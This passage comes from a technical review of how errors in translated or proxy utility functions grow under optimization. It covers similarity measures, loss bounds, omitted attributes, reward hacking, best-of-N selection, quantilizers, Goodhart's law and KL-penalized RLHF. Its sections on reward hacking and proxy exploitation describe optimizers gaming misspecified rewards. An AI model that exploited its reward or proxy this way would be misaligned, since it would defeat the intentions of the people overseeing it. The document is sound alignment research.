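The gap between the cosine and 1 must shrink a hundredfold to cut the error tenfold. The √(2D) bound on lost reward depends on D in the same way.

Most utility directions give smaller errors than this worst case. In 1,000 dimensions, at a cosine of 0.85, the error for a randomly chosen u is typically about 0.017. But the utilities for such a u are also small, typically about 0.032, so the error is still 55 percent of their usual size.

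Researchers usually report the mean cosine over many vectors, so the figures in the table limit only the average error. A mean of 0.96 could come from vectors that all have a cosine of 0.96, or from a translator that gets 98 percent of vectors exactly right and sends the other 2 percent to their opposites. In the second case, the utility error can reach 2, the whole range of the scale.

Many of the distinctions people care about also correspond to small distances in existing embeddings. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity with a paraphrase and with its negation. The cosine similarity between the headline and its negation was 0.93 to 0.97 in nine embedding models. The negation was closer than the paraphrase in eight of them and tied with it in the ninth. The pattern was less extreme over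 a larger set of sentences. For pairs that people had judged nearly equivalent, the models on average put the paraphrase closer than the negation 77 percent of the time.

If the vectors for a statement and its negation have a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97, they are about 0.37 to 0.24 apart. A utility function that gives the statement 1 and its negation 0 must then have a Lipschitz constant L of at least 2.7 to 4.1. To keep Lδ below 0.1, every translated vector would need a cosine of at least 0.9993 to 0.9997 with its target.

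The embeddings do distinguish a concept from its negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that in a model that embeds images and text together, adding "not" moves a text embedding by 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. Cao found that giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation improved how the models handled it, without retraining. The added weight stretches those dimensions, which makes the utility function less steep but also enlarges any translation errors in them. The utility error therefore stays the same unless the translator also becomes more accurate in those dimensions.

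### Similarity scores average over tasks

Researchers often compare two networks with a single similarity score instead of measuring misplacement point by point. Common choices are centered kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and the Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after Procrustes alignment). In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) worked out what such scores imply about the information that a linear readout (a weighted sum of a network's activations) can extract.

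They give both networks the same M inputs and define a task as a list z of target numbers, one for each input. A utility function is one such list. For each network they fit the best linear readout for z, with a penalty on large weights, and measure agreement by multiplying the two readouts' outputs input by input and adding up the products. This gives

agreement on task z = zᵀ K_X K_Y z,

where K_X and K_Y are M-by-M tables of how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs. Averaging over tasks whose targets are uncorrelated and have equal variance gives Tr(K_X K_Y), the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

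CKA = Tr(K_X K_Y) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖).

With a different penalty on the readout, the same calculation gives the mean squared correlation from CCA. Harvey and colleagues also proved that if the Procrustes distance between suitably normalized activations is small, the average gap between readouts is small too. The average gap can also be small when the Procrustes distance is large, if the networks differ slightly in many dimensions, so the Procrustes distance is the stricter measure.

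CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Let λᵢ be the variance along each of a network's independent directions, and suppose the second network is identical except that it lacks one direction, v, that carries value. The formula then gives

CKA = √(1 − λᵥ² / Σλᵢ²).

CKA squares the variances, so a weak direction counts for very little. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan et al., 2025) describes a network that learned to classify an easy feature and a hard one, both perfectly on held-out data. The easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5 percent. If each feature lay along a single direction, deleting the hard one would leave CKA above 0.99, even though no linear readout could then recover it. CCA gives every direction equal weight, but in a large network, losing one direction still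 barely changes the score. If 999 directions out of 1,000 match perfectly and the last not at all, the mean squared correlation is 0.999.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this effect in the language model BERT. They deleted the directions of its last layer one by one, starting with the lowest-variance ones, and trained a linear readout to tell positive from negative film reviews. Before any deletion, the readout was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. They counted a change as detectable once the similarity score showed a bigger difference than it showed between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts.

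| Measure | Directions deleted before the change was detectable | Readout accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Weighted CCA reacted earliest, but it also gave false alarms, rating corresponding layers of two separately trained copies as very different.

In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) proposed a distance that covers the worst task instead of the average one. It limits the gap between the two networks' readouts for every task of bounded size, so it covers the utility function only if that function is within the bound. The gap is still an average over inputs, and the penalty on large weights makes both readouts nearly ignore weak directions. At one of the paper's settings, the readouts keep only about 1 percent of the signal from a direction with 0.01 percent of the variance,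 so losing that direction completely would barely change the distance.

All these measures fit a new readout to each network, using the correct answers for the task. A high score therefore means that people could teach the second network the same values from labelled examples, but not that the old utility function will give the right ratings after translation. Reflecting one network's activations changes none of the scores, because the new readout reverses its weights to match.

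The inputs matter as well as the tasks. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and pushed the hidden units of one group to specialize in single digits. Both groups had a CKA of 0.976 with ordinarily trained networks, and their Procrustes scores did not differ significantly. But the specialized networks classified 28 percent of heavily blurred images correctly, compared with 32 percent for the ordinary networks. This small difference appeared only on inputs unlike those used to compute the scores.

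Stitching is a test that more closely resembles transferring a utility function. Researchers train a small map φ from one network's layer to another's and feed the result into the second network's existing output layers. If those output layers compute the old utility function U, the combination is U∘φ. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) proved that success depends on which maps the researchers allow and on the direction of the stitch, since one network may have discarded information that the other keeps. Two networks count as equivalent for a task only if stitching works both ways, but transferring a utility function requires it to work only from the new model to the old.

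Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, as the share of one layer's variance that a map could reconstruct from the other approached 100 percent, the stitched network became almost certain to keep at least 95 percent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with poor reconstruction also kept that much accuracy, because a task needs only the information relevant to it. A map can therefore be inaccurate in most directions and still transfer one utility function well. But these maps were trained on the task's own labels or on paired activations, and the 95 percent threshold applies to average accuracy over ordinary images.

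## Which errors in a translated utility function are cheap and which are ruinous

A limit on the gap between translated and intended utility is useful only if it also limits the harm an optimizer can do. Suppose an optimizer always picks, from all available states, the one with the highest translated utility. Its loss is the difference in intended utility between the best available state and the one it picks. An error of a given size can cause no loss or an almost total loss, depending on which states the translation misrates, whether it rates them too high or too low, and what the optimizer can give up to get a higher rating.

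### A small error at every state

Suppose the translated utility is off by at most ε at every state. Let s be the state the optimizer picks and b the state with the highest intended utility. Then

U\*(s) ≥ U(φ(s)) − ε ≥ U(φ(b)) − ε ≥ U\*(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the optimizer picked s over b. The chosen state is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, regardless of how many states there are or how thoroughly the optimizer searches. For example, if no error exceeds 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2. The loss can reach that bound when errors in opposite directions give a state worth 0.4 and a state worth 0.6 the same rating of 0.5, because the optimizer may then pick the worse one.

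A similar argument covers agents that collect rewards over many steps. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) derives a bound that depends only on the errors along the paths of two policies (rules for choosing actions), the best one by the true reward and the best one by the substitute. If the substitute is off by at most ε at each step, the agent's average true reward per step is at most 2ε below the best possible.

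The same reasoning gives a tighter limit, which is that the loss is at most error(s) − error(b). Adding the same amount to every rating therefore causes no loss, and neither does underrating bad states. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. The third column below shows the paper's faulty utility function, and the fourth shows an error of nearly the same size in a different place.

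| Outcome | Intended utility | Crash overrated | Best outcome underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimizer's loss | | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If a translated utility function underrates the best outcome, an agent maximizing it loses only the difference in utility between that outcome and the next best, which is often small when there are many good options. If the function overrates the worst outcome, the agent can choose that outcome and lose the full difference between the best and the worst.

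A proxy utility function that is accurate at nearly every state can still rate the worst state highest. Cross and colleagues proved this for continuous utility functions on a bounded space. For any tolerance and any probability, however small, there is such a proxy that stays within the tolerance of the intended utility except in a region with less than that probability. They construct it by adding a thin spike to the intended utility at the worst state. They note that this proxy isn't natural, and that the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce anything like it.

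### Wrong weights

Many utility functions weigh several goods against one another, and a translation may get the weights wrong. Suppose an agent divides a fixed budget among several goods, spending a share xᵢ on good i, and the intended utility is

U\*(x) = Σ cᵢ ln xᵢ,

where the weights cᵢ add up to 1. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, since each doubling of a good adds the same utility. The best budget gives each good a share equal to its weight. An agent with translated weights ĉᵢ will spend those shares instead, so it loses

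Σ cᵢ ln cᵢ − Σ cᵢ ln ĉᵢ = Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ/ĉᵢ) = KL(c‖ĉ).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used to compare predictions, applied here to weights. The table shows the loss when the correct weights for the two goods are equal. The last column gives the budget cut that would cause the same loss for an agent with the correct weights.

| Translated weights | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
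|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 1 and 0 | unbounded | 100% |

Small errors lose very little utility here because the intended utility is nearly flat around its peak. If each weight is off by d, the loss is about 2d², so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

This result does not follow from the 2ε bound. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.1 × (ln x₁ − ln x₂), which grows without limit as the second good's share approaches zero, so no finite ε bounds it. But the optimizer avoids those budgets because their translated utility is also very low. So a small error at every state is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

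The last row of the table differs in kind from the others because an agent that gives the second good no weight spends nothing on it, and the intended utility falls to minus infinity.

### Omitted attributes

A translated utility function omits an attribute if φ maps states that differ only in that attribute to the same old state. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this isn't obvious in general. Extreme values seem likely if the optimizer has to push the variables in the objective to unusual values, but less so if ordinary values will do.

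*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which omitting attributes from a utility function is certain to be ruinous. In the paper's model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people's utility rises with each one. Raising any attribute uses limited resources. A robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes, and it gradually changes the world to maximize that proxy.

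If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher rating.

Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero. Anyone who saw only the rise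 would conclude that the proxy was working.

The loss stops there because negative values also have positive squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. In the general model, lowering an attribute always frees resources, and the loss can be unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that the feasible states above each utility level form a bounded set. The second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Without it, the result can fail for some incomplete proxies. For example, if people value two attributes equally at every level and both use the same resources, a robot that ignores one swaps it for the other without any loss of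 utility.

Diminishing returns are a common reason the second condition holds, because each further gain in the proxy is worth less and each further cut elsewhere does more harm. They mean that small errors in the weights do little harm, as in the budget example, but that leaving out something valuable is ruinous.

NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews, which question how widely the model applies. One reviewer wrote that the result depends heavily on the assumption of strict increase in every attribute, and that the setting is too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem. The assumption matters because an optimizer gains nothing by lowering an omitted attribute unless that frees something it can use. The theorem therefore describes what happens when omitted values compete with the proxy for resources, but it doesn't show how often they do.

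### Remedies for omission

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The simpler is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. One reviewer objected that this can be undesirable in a world that changes by itself. If the proxy omits a growing tree's height, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back.

Designers who have a translation map φ can at least look for omissions, because φ sends states that differ only in an omitted feature to the same old state. But most of the differences that φ ignores are probably trivial, such as the exact positions of single atoms, and no agent could hold all of them fixed.

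The other remedy is for people to update the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most, measured by the utility gained per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the robot may waste resources, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Even with an efficient robot, the guarantee ends once the J + 1 most important attributes matter equally, where J is the number of attributes the proxy can include.

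Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model. At each update, the proxy then includes the attributes that matter most and least per unit of resources, and the robot holds the rest fixed while it trades one group for the other. The same reviewer pointed out that people would need to know their true utility function to pick these attributes, in which case they could give it to the robot.

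### When wrong weights are as bad as omission

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximizing a proxy utility function is harmful. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but objected that it covers only proxies that leave out attributes. A proxy could also include everything people care about but simplify how those things trade off.

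Cross and colleagues studied proxies that rise with every attribute people value but may trade them off at the wrong rates. Maximizing such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. They proved that for any point on the frontier, some such proxy ranks that point highest. Wrong trade-offs can therefore lead to the worst point on the frontier, but not to anything worse. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, but may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. If people would accept every point on the frontier, errors in the trade-offs are tolerable.

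Even a small rating error can lead to the worst outcome when returns don't diminish. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can either stay or move on to a goal state with a large reward. The goal state sends it back to the common state.

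Suppose the goal is worth 20 and it takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state. An agent that keeps cycling earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose a translation then rates the intermediate state at +1 instead of −1. Staying there earns 1 per step under the translated utility, while cycling earns about 0.21. An optimizer therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

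The error is 2 on a scale that runs from −1 to 20. The 2ε bound holds but is useless, because it allows a loss of 4 per step and the best and worst policies differ by only 1.19. If the goal is worth 1,000 and leaving the common state takes 100,000 steps, an error of just over 1, about 0.1 percent of the scale, causes the same failure. The error must therefore be small compared with the differences in utility the agent can bring about, which may be much smaller than the full scale.

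Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of error when a system learns goals from people's choices. A person may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, and a learner that ignores the reason may conclude that they enjoy vegetables. Marklund and colleagues proved for their three-state example that if people choose partly according to what they expect to happen later, a common method of learning rewards makes this mistake, and an optimizer then stays in the intermediate state.

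In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In their model, most outcomes are much worse than the present, so a capable agent with an arbitrary goal does far more harm than one that acts at random. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimizer of a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. For a translated utility function, those bits would have to come from the old function and the data used to build the map. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

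### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A stricter test is whether a proxy ever ranks two policies in the wrong order. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the first function and lower on the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising the score on one can never lower the score on the other. Two functions are unhackable but of little interest if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically.

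Skalse and colleagues proved that nothing else passes if the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose its actions at random. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights, so each reward function has a direction in which changing these frequencies raises the expected reward fastest. If the directions for two functions differ at all, some small change in behaviour raises one expected reward and lowers the other, and stochastic policies allow all such changes. The result still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

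Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom equally makes the proxy unhackable, because it then never ranks fewer clean rooms above more.

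Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward function can only rank them the same way, reverse them or tie them. The theorem guarantees that some unhackable partner exists, but a given translation may not be one.

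Optimizing an unhackable proxy can lose value, and optimizing a hackable one can lose none. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but a robot that maximizes it may leave the kitchen dirty and lose a third of the value. Now suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy values each at 1. This proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although they are worth less. But a robot that maximizes it cleans all three rooms and so loses no value.

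The theorem also does not distinguish small errors from large ones. If a translation gets every policy's value right to within ε, it can still put two policies in the wrong order, but only if their intended values differ by at most 2ε. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and suggest counting only reversals above some threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and co-authors, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if optimizing it gives a worse result than a reference policy, such as the one already in use. By this standard, a translation with an error of at most ε is safe whenever the reference policy is at least 2ε below the best policy in intended value.

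An agent with a correct utility function can still misjudge which states its actions will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to this case and finds that, with stochastic policies, two world models that rank policies differently will always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The size of these reversals again depends on the error, but here also on how far ahead the agent plans.

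Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' probabilities for what happens next differ by at most 0.001. If the agent plans about 10 steps ahead, the two models' values for any policy differ by at most 0.09 out of a possible 10. At 100 steps, they can differ by 9 out of a possible 100, so the relative error is about ten times as large. An error in the utility function itself doesn't compound this way. If each step's reward is off by at most 0.001, the total is off by at most 0.1 percent of its range at either horizon.

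## What strong selection does to a small average error

A limit on the error at every state protects against even the most thorough search, but testers can rarely check every state. They usually measure the average error instead. A small average error gives some protection, and how much depends on how strongly the optimizer selects.

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a translation is exact except in a region with probability 0.001 under the base distribution. Every state in that region has a true utility of 0, but the translation rates it above every state outside the region. The average error is at most 0.001. The optimizer uses best-of-N, which draws N options at random from the base distribution and picks the one with the highest translated utility. The probability that at least one draw comes from the bad region, and so that the optimizer picks a worthless option, is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

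| Options drawn | Chance of picking a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The translation and its average error are the same in every row. Only the number of options changes.

### How much selection can multiply an error

An optimizer that picks at random from the top fraction q of options makes each of those options 1/q times as likely as before and never picks the rest. Its average error is therefore 1/q times whatever the top options contributed to the original average. They can't have contributed more than all of it, so

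average error after selection ≤ (average error over the base distribution) / q.

If an optimizer picks from the top fraction q of options, the average error before selection must be below δq to guarantee that the average error after selection stays below δ. For δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.001 when the optimizer picks from the top 1 percent and 0.0000001 when it picks from the top millionth. The same bound holds for best-of-N with N in place of 1/q, because taking the best of N draws makes any option at most N times as likely to be selected.

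Improving this bound requires knowing more about the errors. If the optimizer in the example picks from the top 0.001 of options, every pick lies in the bad region, and the error can reach 0.001/0.001 = 1.

Some tests report the root-mean-square error instead, which gives large errors more weight. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used it to analyse best-of-N for language models. There the options are candidate answers, and a reward model, usually a network trained on people's judgements, rates them. They compared best-of-N with a rival that gives better answers. If the root-mean-square error is ε, and constants and logarithms are left out, best-of-N falls short of the rival by at most

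C/N + ε√N.

C measures how much more often the rival gives its answers than the language model does. The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger draw is more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because a larger draw is also more likely to include a rare answer that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues proved that this growth actually occurs in some cases. The best N is proportional to ε to the power −2/3. If the error falls a thousandfold, the best N therefore rises about a hundredfold, and the upper bound on the loss falls only about a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues warn that in practice it may be impossible to know the N at which results start to get worse.

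They also designed a selection rule that avoids this decline. It picks among options rated above a cutoff, with probability proportional to how far each rating exceeds the cutoff, instead of always taking the top-rated option. Its loss is at most about ε√C however many options it draws, but they proved that no rule can guarantee a loss below ε√C/4. For a rival that picks from the truly best fraction q, C is 1/q. So no rule can guarantee coming within 0.1 of the best millionth of options unless ε is below 0.0004.

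Realistic searches can be much stronger than that. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 on the single plan chosen as best would require an average error below 10⁻²¹, which no test could establish. As q approaches zero, the 1/q bound no longer rules out any error, and only a limit on the largest error is still useful, such as the one that keeps the loss within 2ε. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound for best-of-N that depends on the reward model's largest error and stays finite as N grows.

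### Quantilizers

Another response is to fix q in advance. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. This distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the guarantee that, if actions have hidden harms, the expected harm of picking from the top 10 percent is at most 10 times that of picking from the whole distribution, and for the top 1 percent it is at most 100 times. This is the 1/q bound with harms in place of errors. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep to such a limit.

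The guarantee depends on what the hidden errors are like. The post *when to use quantilization* works through several cases:

- If errors can only overrate an action, and by any amount, quantilizing gives the best guarantee.
- If no action is overrated by more than a fixed amount c, maximizing is safe to within c of the rating.
- If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, and the designer knows only their net average, the only strategy with a guarantee is to imitate the trusted distribution.

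Testing a translation by comparing average translated utility with average intended utility can miss large errors. Suppose a translation overrates half the options by 10 and underrates the other half by 10. The two averages are equal, so this test would show no error. If the options are otherwise similar, the top half by rating consists of the overrated ones, each 10 worse than its rating. The 1/q bound still holds, but only for the mean absolute error, which is 10.

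Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. An agent that picks from the top 10 percent in each of ten independent decisions can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The multiplier is still 10 if the errors of separate decisions add up, but it can be 10¹⁰ if the harm comes from the combination, as when many small trades crash a market. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

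Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, but they ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error. They also note that lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The table at the start of this section shows the same pattern, with the optimizer doing well about nine times in ten at 100 draws.

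### What a high correlation guarantees

Many tests report neither kind of average error but a correlation between the proxy and the goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved what a correlation implies once an agent starts to select. Let r be the correlation between translated and intended utility over the base distribution. For any new way of choosing among the same options,

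intended gain ≥ (1/r) × (translated gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Each gain is the rise in average utility over the base distribution, in units of that utility's standard deviation under the base distribution. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new choices depart from the base distribution. It is the ratio of each option's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new choices, minus 1. For an optimizer that picks from the top fraction q, every ratio is 1/q, so χ² = 1/q − 1.

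The proof starts by rescaling both utilities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then subtracting r times the intended utility from the translated utility. Over the base distribution, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of distribution can shift the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). The translated gain can therefore exceed r times the intended gain by at most this amount, which rearranges to the theorem.

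Suppose the ratings follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.99. The ratings of the top 1 percent of options average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With χ² equal to 99, the amount to subtract is √(0.0199 × 99), or 1.40. The guaranteed gain is (2.67 − 1.40)/0.99, or about 1.3 standard deviations. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Fraction selected | Translated gain | Guaranteed at r = 0.9 | Guaranteed at r = 0.99 | Guaranteed at r = 0.999 |
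|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| 1% | 2.67 | none | 1.27 | 2.22 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | none | none | 1.96 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | none | none | none |

At a correlation of 0.99, the guarantee peaks at about 1.5 standard deviations when the optimizer picks from roughly the top 3 percent. It disappears when the optimizer picks from about the top 0.2 percent.

Strong selection can be harmless even without a guarantee. If the translated and intended utilities are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.99, the top 0.1 percent of options by translated utility have an average intended utility 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, almost as high as their average translated utility. But selection can also do harm at the same correlation. Suppose the two utilities are equal for every option outside the top 0.1 percent, but the intended utility is 4.4 standard deviations lower than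 the translated utility for every option inside it. The correlation over all options is still 0.99, yet the top 0.1 percent are now, on average, about one standard deviation worse than a random option. A tester who knows only the correlation can't tell these two cases apart.

The theorem also covers agents that act over many steps, provided that χ² compares how often the agent reaches each situation, not just how likely it is to take each action. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no limit on changes to the action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee, because a slight change in behaviour at one point can lead to very different situations later.

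### Thin and thick tails

We can conclude more if we know the shape of the error distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a proxy that equals the goal plus an error independent of the goal, and examined the correlation between proxy and goal among only the selected options. If that correlation falls to zero, the proxy no longer helps to choose among them. If it becomes negative, those with the highest proxy values tend to be worse than the other selected options.

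The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Normal errors have a thin tail. Errors that follow a power law have a thick one, because doubling the size of an error always makes it rarer by the same factor, however large it already is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang express the size of the error by the ratio of its standard deviation to that of the goal,

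ε = √(1/r² − 1),

where r is the correlation before selection. For thick-tailed errors, they find that the trouble can start once the selected fraction is about as small as ε. For normal errors, the correlation among the selected options stays clearly positive until the fraction is roughly as small as exp(−1/(2ε²)).

| Correlation before selection | ε | Smallest safe fraction, thick-tailed error | Smallest safe fraction, normal error |
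|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | about half | about 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | about 14% | about 2 in 10¹¹ |
| 0.99995 | 0.01 | about 1% | less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |

With a correlation of 0.99, an optimizer could safely pick the best of billions of options if the errors were normal, but only from the top seventh if the errors had thick tails. With thick-tailed errors, picking safely from the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

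The thick-tailed column is a rule of thumb for goals with an upper limit. When the goal also follows a power law, excellent options are common enough to appear alongside overrated ones among the top scorers. In one such case, with ε equal to 1/256, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that selection became harmful only at about the top 1 in 4 million options. If the goal's tail is thicker than the error's, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options approaches 1 as selection gets stronger, so the proxy becomes more reliable.

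A negative correlation among the selected options also doesn't mean that those options are bad. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the overall correlation is 0.99, and errors become 16 times rarer each time their size doubles, we can calculate the average intended utility of the selected options directly.

| Fraction selected | Average intended utility | With perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|
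| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.9995 |
| 0.001% | 0.69 | 0.999995 |

Selection is most useful at around the top 4 percent. With stricter selection, the optimizer increasingly selects for error, so the average falls slowly back towards 0.5, the value of a random choice, but never below it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this pattern, in which further selection lowers the goal, a strong Goodhart's law. Under a weak Goodhart's law, further selection is merely useless. For example, if the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the average goal stops changing after a certain point.

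### When errors depend on the goal

These results assume that bad options are no more likely to be overrated than good ones. Without that assumption, stronger selection can drive the average goal value of the selected options towards minus infinity, even if the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which the errors have slightly thicker tails where the goal is lower. Only a very large error can produce an extreme rating, and very large errors are most common among the worst options.

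Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, this dependence does no serious damage. The average goal keeps rising without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the correlation among the selected options falls to zero. They call this a benign Goodhart's law. The limits in the normal column above are therefore not points at which harm begins.

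The result is very different in their thick-tailed example. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly where it is close to 0. As the optimizer's rating threshold rises, the average goal among the selected options falls toward 0, the lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi report that it falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. This does not contradict the earlier results, because the comparison holds the rating threshold fixed, and a thinner tail leaves fewer options above any high threshold. If the same small fraction q is selected in each case, the average goal in this example is about q whatever the tail. The top 1 percent average about 0.01, compared with 1 for a random choice.

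### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Developers of language models rarely pick from a fixed top fraction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model to earn high ratings from a reward model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and original models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model.

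They proved that a small KL divergence from the original model doesn't limit a policy's average rating if the original model's ratings have a heavy tail, which they define as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average rating and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose ratings start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x³, so that they average 1.5. Ratings above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average rating of about 16.5 and a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. For comparison, always picking from the top 1 percent of answers gives a divergence of 4.6.

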